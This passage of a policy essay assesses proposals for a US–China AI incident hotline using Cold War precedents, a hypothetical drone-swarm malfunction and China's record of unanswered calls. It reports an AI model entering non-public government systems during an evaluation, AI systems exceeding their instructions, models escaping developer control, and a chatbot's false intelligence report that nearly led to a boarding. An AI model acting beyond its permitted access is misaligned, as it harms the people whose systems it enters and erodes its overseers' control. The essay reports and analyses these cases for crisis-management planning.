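| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | US and Soviet ships and aircraft that met at sea | Standard signals, under agreed rules of behaviour | CNAS in 2021; Shugart |
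| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Permanently staffed government centres | Short notices in fixed formats, mostly about arms control treaties | Elmgren and Koh |
| US–China maritime talks, 1998 | Defence officials, at regular meetings | Views on the safety of encounters at sea and in the air | Godek and Elmgren; Shugart |

A leaders' hotline connects the people with the most authority, but they are unlikely to understand a technical fault, and their messages take time to reach someone who does. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment described how China routes hotline messages in an interview with Mishra (2024), *China*. A telecommunications directorate in the leadership's central office typically receives messages on the presidential line and forwards them. It reportedly also receives messages on the defence line first and decides which military office should get them.

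Zhao also described a US–China line for space, which an American military centre can use to warn its Chinese counterparts of imminent satellite collisions without going through the foreign ministry or the embassies. This is probably the closest existing equivalent to the technical channel that Elmgren and Koh want, although a satellite's path is much easier to describe than the behaviour of an AI agent.

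The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are a model for combining diplomats with specialists. A State Department official directs the American centre, and a senior military officer serves as deputy. Elmgren and Koh suggest that an AI centre could have a State Department director and a deputy from CAISI.

Sara Al-Sayed of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, sees merit in the centres' short, formatted notices, because designing them would force governments to think through technical and organisational problems. But Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, considers the model pointless without regulation of AI companies. The centres send notices about what governments do with their weapons, whereas private companies develop the most advanced AI. American companies voluntarily give their models to the government for testing, and some recent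 hacking incidents came to light only because companies reported them.

Elmgren and Koh agree that domestic incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start building the channel now because mature reporting systems might take too long to develop. They have the better argument about timing, since the two governments can agree on contacts and message formats while they work on domestic rules. Al-Sayed is right that the information shared would be limited in the meantime, because a government cannot pass on an incident that a company has kept to itself. Cantwell's framework would address both problems but would need much more from Congress.

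The Incidents at Sea Agreement works mainly through rules for ships and aircraft that come close to each other. Such rules are well suited to drones because the other side can see whether a drone obeys them, even if nobody outside can inspect its software. The agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions between the US and Soviet navies, but Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ones in the 1980s. The model has also drawn some interest in China. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army, cited it in a 2020 article that called for confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI.

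The United States and China have maritime agreements, but these are poorly suited to drones. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, found that the two countries' 2014 memorandum on encounters at sea appears to exclude uncrewed warships. Under the memorandum, commanders should not shine lasers at the other side's personnel, but it includes no guidance on blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its communications. The trade publication Breaking Defense reported that some broader maritime rules are also written for crewed ships, for example by requiring lookouts around the clock.

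Shugart also tested his proposals in a tabletop exercise, in which experts played out an imagined crisis. The results suggested that such measures might fail in a full-blown crisis, when both sides could prefer to use drones freely because losing one kills no one. His rules would therefore be most useful in ordinary times, by making accidents less likely to start a crisis.

Godek and Elmgren draw a different lesson from the maritime talks, arguing that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something useful from it. That is a fair reading, since the talks have existed since 1998, but politics has still affected them. Military contact has been limited in Trump's second term, and the first working-group talks came only in April 2025, according to *Don't Blink*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

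### A malfunctioning drone swarm in the South China Sea

Ruhl's drone scenario shows how much the channel's design would matter. He described only the malfunction and the wish to explain it, so the other details here are illustrative. Suppose 20 American drone boats stop responding to their operators at two in the morning and head for a reef where China has a garrison.

Under Ruhl's proposals for a dedicated line and an AI accidents agreement, Washington might already have notified China when it deployed drones of this type. The operators would report the fault to Washington, where an official would decide whether it met the notification threshold. If the agreement copied the 1971 wording, the test would be whether the incident could create a risk of nuclear war. Armed boats heading for a garrison might not meet that test, so an AI agreement would need a lower threshold to cover them reliably.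 If the official decided to give notice, Washington would tell Beijing over the dedicated line that it had lost control of the boats and intended no attack.

Under Godek and Elmgren's design, the standing dialogue has already settled what counts as an incident and what a notice should contain. The alert goes through a defence channel, most likely the Defense Telephone Link, because the boats are military hardware. If a call still needed 48 hours' notice, the boats would reach the reef long before it took place, so the design depends on the two militaries changing that procedure in advance. With that change, an American officer could send the boats' number, position and weapons in an agreed format, and a Chinese officer could check the position against radar.

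In either case, the Americans may not yet know whether their software failed or Chinese jamming cut the connection. Their safest first message would report only that they have lost control, which is true whatever the cause. Shugart's idea would help because boats that could signal their own loss of control would warn nearby Chinese ships without waiting for Washington or Beijing.

The next problem is stopping the boats. If Ruhl's version kept the 1971 duty to deal with one's own stray weapon, the United States would have to try to disable or sink them. It would need to warn China first, because explosions near a garrison could look like an attack. Godek and Elmgren's published outline contains no such duty, so the two sides would have to rely on whatever procedures they had agreed on in their dialogue. China might also want to seize a boat. Under the 2014 memorandum, neither side should board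 or salvage the other's military vessels without consent, but the memorandum appears to exclude uncrewed warships, so the two countries could end up arguing during the crisis about whether it applies.

The two designs differ most once the boats are under control. On Ruhl's line, the exchange could end with a short American message that the danger is over, and Washington would have no clear duty to explain the cause. Godek and Elmgren would have officials meet afterwards to review what failed and whether the warning came in time. They could write a closing report and correct the notice format if it had caused confusion. The report might still give few details about the fault, because a full explanation could show China how to disable the next swarm.

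## Does the nuclear hotline analogy fit China and AI incidents?

Both designs for the drone emergency depend on someone in Beijing accepting the American message and acting on it. China has ignored or refused American calls in several past crises, so critics doubt it would answer a new line. AI incidents may also be too different from the missile accidents Washington and Moscow feared for the analogy to hold.

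### The existing lines and their record

The United States and China announced their first hotline, a secure telephone link between the two presidents, in April 1998, two years after a military confrontation in the Taiwan Strait. They agreed on the Defense Telephone Link in February 2008, after years of American effort. The two militaries added video calls in 2015, and the governments set up a separate hotline for cybercrime in 2016. Tong Zhao explained that a message on either of the first two lines may go to a central telecommunications office in Beijing before it reaches a decision-maker.

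Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, describe six crises in which Americans tried to reach the Chinese side.

| Year | Crisis | American attempt | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | The United States accidentally bombs China's embassy in Belgrade | President Clinton calls President Jiang Zemin | Jiang refuses the call for several days |
| 2001 | A US Navy aircraft and a Chinese fighter collide | The US ambassador calls the foreign ministry | The ministry answers after 12 hours |
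| 2016 | A Chinese vessel seizes an American underwater drone | Americans radio the vessel to ask for it back | The crew acknowledges the messages, then ignores them |
| 2020 | Beijing fears that Trump will start a crisis before the US election | General Mark Milley uses the Defense Telephone Link | His counterpart takes the call, and Milley reassures him |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | Milley and the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, try to reach their counterparts | Neither gets through |
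| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | Austin uses the Defense Telephone Link | China's defence minister refuses the call |

The Americans weren't using a hotline in 2001 and 2016, so those cases show a reluctance to talk rather than the failure of a particular line. All six attempts came from the American side, so they provide little evidence about whether China would report its own accidents, which an incident channel would also require.

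### Why Beijing has not answered

Freeman and McFarland took their title from the argument that Chinese leaders see hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders", which make the United States feel safe enough to take more risks. Beijing wants American military operations near its coast to stop. In its view, a hotline that makes those operations safer also makes them look legitimate.

Slow decisions may matter just as much. According to Freeman and McFarland, nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days or longer. A junior official who spoke to a foreign government without permission could be accused of foreign influence.

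China may also withhold calls as leverage. Chinese strategists have described crises as opportunities to show resolve and strengthen a negotiating position. After the balloon incident, the Chinese defence ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation, suggesting that it saw talks as a reward for better behaviour.

Two Chinese scholars whom Freeman and McFarland cite offer reasons that have more to do with military strength. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were evenly matched, whereas China is weaker than the United States and cannot be as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University argues that Beijing prioritizes building up its ability to retaliate, and keeping it secret, over reassuring Washington.

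The explanations lead to different expectations for AI incidents. If Beijing mainly objects to making American patrols safer, it might ignore a call about a stray American drone but welcome one about a runaway civilian model. If slow decisions are the main problem, Beijing will be slow to respond to alerts on any subject. And if Beijing withholds calls as leverage, the channel will be least reliable when relations are worst.

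### Would an AI alert be different?

The best reason to expect China to respond differently is that in 2020, when Beijing thought an American attack might be coming, it took a call that could reassure it. An alert that an AI system has malfunctioned would offer the same kind of reassurance. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS told Lim and Kok that a notification mechanism does not require strategic trust, only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable.

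Chinese officials have described the danger in similar terms. A 2021 government position paper quoted by Lonergan warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. AI is also a formal responsibility of the foreign ministry's arms control department, according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Beijing also went ahead with the New York talks on 20 September, twelve days after three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, a dispute that was directly about AI, though milder than one over Taiwan.

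This reply works better for some incidents than for others. A message about drones near a Chinese reef also concerns American patrols, and Beijing could object to the drones' presence. The reply also leaves the problem of delay unsolved, although an alert can be useful without a considered answer. Christian Ruhl has suggested a text line on which the recipient can acknowledge a message without formally replying, and Freeman and McFarland think this might suit a system in which junior officials cannot speak for the government. Someone would still have to show the message to a commander before the commander acted.

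Getting Beijing to send alerts may be harder than getting it to read them, because an official who reports a Chinese accident has to get permission first and then admit a failure to a rival.

### Deciding what to report

Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, used Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), he argued that Washington and Beijing have not agreed which incidents call for an alert or what each side should do after one, so one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

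Without a notification threshold, the channel could carry far too much or nothing at all. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites a British organisation, CLTR, that had recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems getting out of control by August. July alone had 306, about ten a day, and hardly any of them would interest a foreign government. The commentary also raises the political problem of who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security. According to the commentary, China insists on equal treatment and doesn't want one side to control the definition.

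The 1963 hotline worked without a definition of "emergency", so a US–China AI hotline could also work without an agreed threshold for using it. But Washington and Moscow could both picture the accidents they feared, while Washington and Beijing have no shared idea of what an AI incident would look like. A short list of example incidents that both sides would report, and a few that neither would, might be more useful than a definition.

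### Knowing who did it, and believing the message

A government whose AI system has broken into a foreign network may know much less about what happened than Johnson knew about the aircraft he sent towards the *Liberty*. According to AsiaOne, Melanie Sisson of Brookings points out that the system could have malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or fallen under somebody else's control. The country under attack would struggle to tell whether the intrusion was accidental or ordered.

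Misreading intent could be very dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) warned that a country could mistake cyber espionage against its early-warning systems for a destructive attack, because some of those systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Al-Sayed notes that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review allows for a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposes a military hotline on which a government could describe an unusual AI operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. "Still under investigation" would suit the first hour, when the cause is unknown. But a government that had ordered a cyberattack could lie and send the same message to delay retaliation.

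The recipient would have some protection against a false alert. If the sender promises to shut the system down, the recipient can see whether the intrusion stops, and a real attacker would have to end the attack to keep up the lie. A government caught lying would also struggle to get anyone to believe its next alert, though that might not deter it in a war.

Honest alerts also have a drawback, because they can reveal sensitive information. If Washington warned Beijing that an American model had got into a Chinese power company's network, it would be admitting that the model could do this, and perhaps that its developer could not contain it. Beijing would reveal a weakness if it confirmed the damage. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details, according to EconoTimes. An alert could likewise give the affected network, the time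 and the traffic to block without explaining how the model got in. This seems workable for a civilian model, but a military that had lost control of a secret cyber weapon would have a much stronger reason to keep quiet.

### Companies may know before governments

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records, EconoTimes reports. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

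The delay of about three months could have arisen at several points. A company has to notice what its model did, recognise that the system it entered belongs to a foreign government, and decide whom to tell. If it tells only its own government, officials there have to judge the report and pass it on. A US–China channel would speed up only that final message between governments, which need not take long anyway. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, even a fully staffed hotline in Washington would not have helped until OpenAI reported the incident.

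Australia is also a US ally with little reason to suspect an American attack. If Chinese investigators had found a similar intrusion on their own, they might have spent the summer deciding how to retaliate.

Al-Sayed adds that a channel between governments could draw attention away from the developer responsible for the failure. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, asks whether the two governments would use the mechanism effectively. Lim and Kok list the absence of private companies as another gap. The obvious remedy is a domestic law requiring companies to report such incidents quickly, which either country could pass without the other's agreement.

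### Events faster than a message

Jiang warns that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. One country's defensive AI could respond to suspicious activity, and the other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understands what happened. In 1967, a hotline message took at best 12 minutes to arrive and be translated, which would be too slow to interrupt two programs that react in seconds.

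The danger extends beyond cyberspace. CNAS (2022) noted that American and Chinese nuclear command and control still required a human decision, but that shipboard defence systems, which could be involved in a naval confrontation, did not. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis, so even a prompt alert might get lost.

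A hotline can still help with what humans decide next. Two automated systems might damage each other's networks within a minute, but a decision to fire a missile in response would probably take longer, and a message could arrive in that time. Sisson's proposal that only humans be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure would make such a pause more likely. A hotline would be close to useless if either country let its machines retaliate without human approval, so the objection from speed is partly an argument for agreeing on limits as well as a hotline.

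### When neither government is responsible

Some incidents will start with criminals, terrorists or a third country. In September, Anthropic said it had stopped an Iran-linked actor from using its Claude models to collect targeting material on American naval forces (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). Anthropic could do this because it controlled access to its models. Nobody can do the same with open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, because anyone can download them and run them on their own machines.

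If somebody used a downloaded Chinese model to attack an American hospital, Beijing might know no more about the attacker than Washington did. It could truthfully deny responsibility, but a guilty government would deny it too. Still, this is the easiest sort of incident to discuss politically, because neither side has to admit to anything. The governments could use a channel to warn that a dangerous tool was in circulation or to request the developer's help.

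### The Chinese cargo ship

A recent episode has made the fear of an AI-caused conflict more concrete. Biddle (2026) argued in The Intercept that it could have led to human extinction, in an article titled *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*. His account relies on Lillis and Cohen's (2026) CNN report, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

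In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship in the Middle East, according to CNN, which spoke to four people familiar with the case. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format seems to have made the error look credible. According to Schuler, military aircraft were already in the air, and two of the sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board. Officials called off the operation after examining the intelligence more closely.

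CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to its questions, and a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry said they were not aware of the matter, according to Huxiu. The evidence for the false report and the preparations is therefore consistent accounts from anonymous sources. Only one source judged that the episode "almost started a war". A boarding would have been a serious provocation, but nobody knows how China would have responded, and Biddle's talk of extinction goes far beyond the reporting.

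Huxiu suggests in a commentary that the episode led to the incident channel, because CNN published its story on 18 September and the two governments met two days later, though it acknowledges that neither government has linked the two. American officials had wanted a channel since the spring, well before the story came out. They may have known about the ship by then, but no public evidence connects it to the proposal.

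A hotline probably wouldn't have prevented the near miss. The Americans didn't know that they had an AI incident to report, and they cancelled the operation once an official reread the evidence and found the error. They could have asked Beijing about the cargo beforehand, but that would have revealed the planned boarding, and they might not have believed a denial. CNN found no single standard for checking AI-generated information across the US military and intelligence agencies, and such a standard would have helped more here than a hotline.

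The channel would have mattered if the boarding had gone ahead, because Washington could have used it to tell Beijing that it had acted on a false report and was withdrawing. It is unclear whether the boarding would count as an AI incident under the September texts, because humans planned and ordered the operation.

### Where the 1963 conditions hold

President Kennedy said in 1963 that a direct line could help avoid "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings of the other's actions" (quoted in Miller). The line did this best when the leaders directly controlled the source of the danger, feared the same kind of accident and wanted to hear from each other.

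Military AI accidents fit the hotline model fairly well. A navy owns its drones and will usually notice quickly when it loses contact with them, and the other side can often check what it is told. The main weakness is that China may not be willing to listen, because many of these accidents would happen during the American operations that Beijing wants to end. But China took Milley's call when it feared an attack, and armed drones heading for a Chinese garrison could cause the same fear.

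The hotline analogy fits cyber incidents less well. Both countries depend on vulnerable networks, so they share an interest in avoiding mistaken retaliation. But a government that launched a secret operation has good reason to hide it, and a government may not know that one of its companies caused an intrusion. The government receiving a message can verify only part of it. The message could still give investigators time to work, provided that people rather than software decide whether to retaliate.

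When a civilian model escapes its developer's control, the two governments may have the most to gain from talking, since the model could threaten both of them and no patrol or territory is at stake. But neither president controls the model. A US president would have to learn of the escape from a company before warning Beijing, and might have no way to stop the model. The 1971 duty to report an accident is a closer precedent for these incidents than a leaders' hotline, and companies would have to take part in the reporting.
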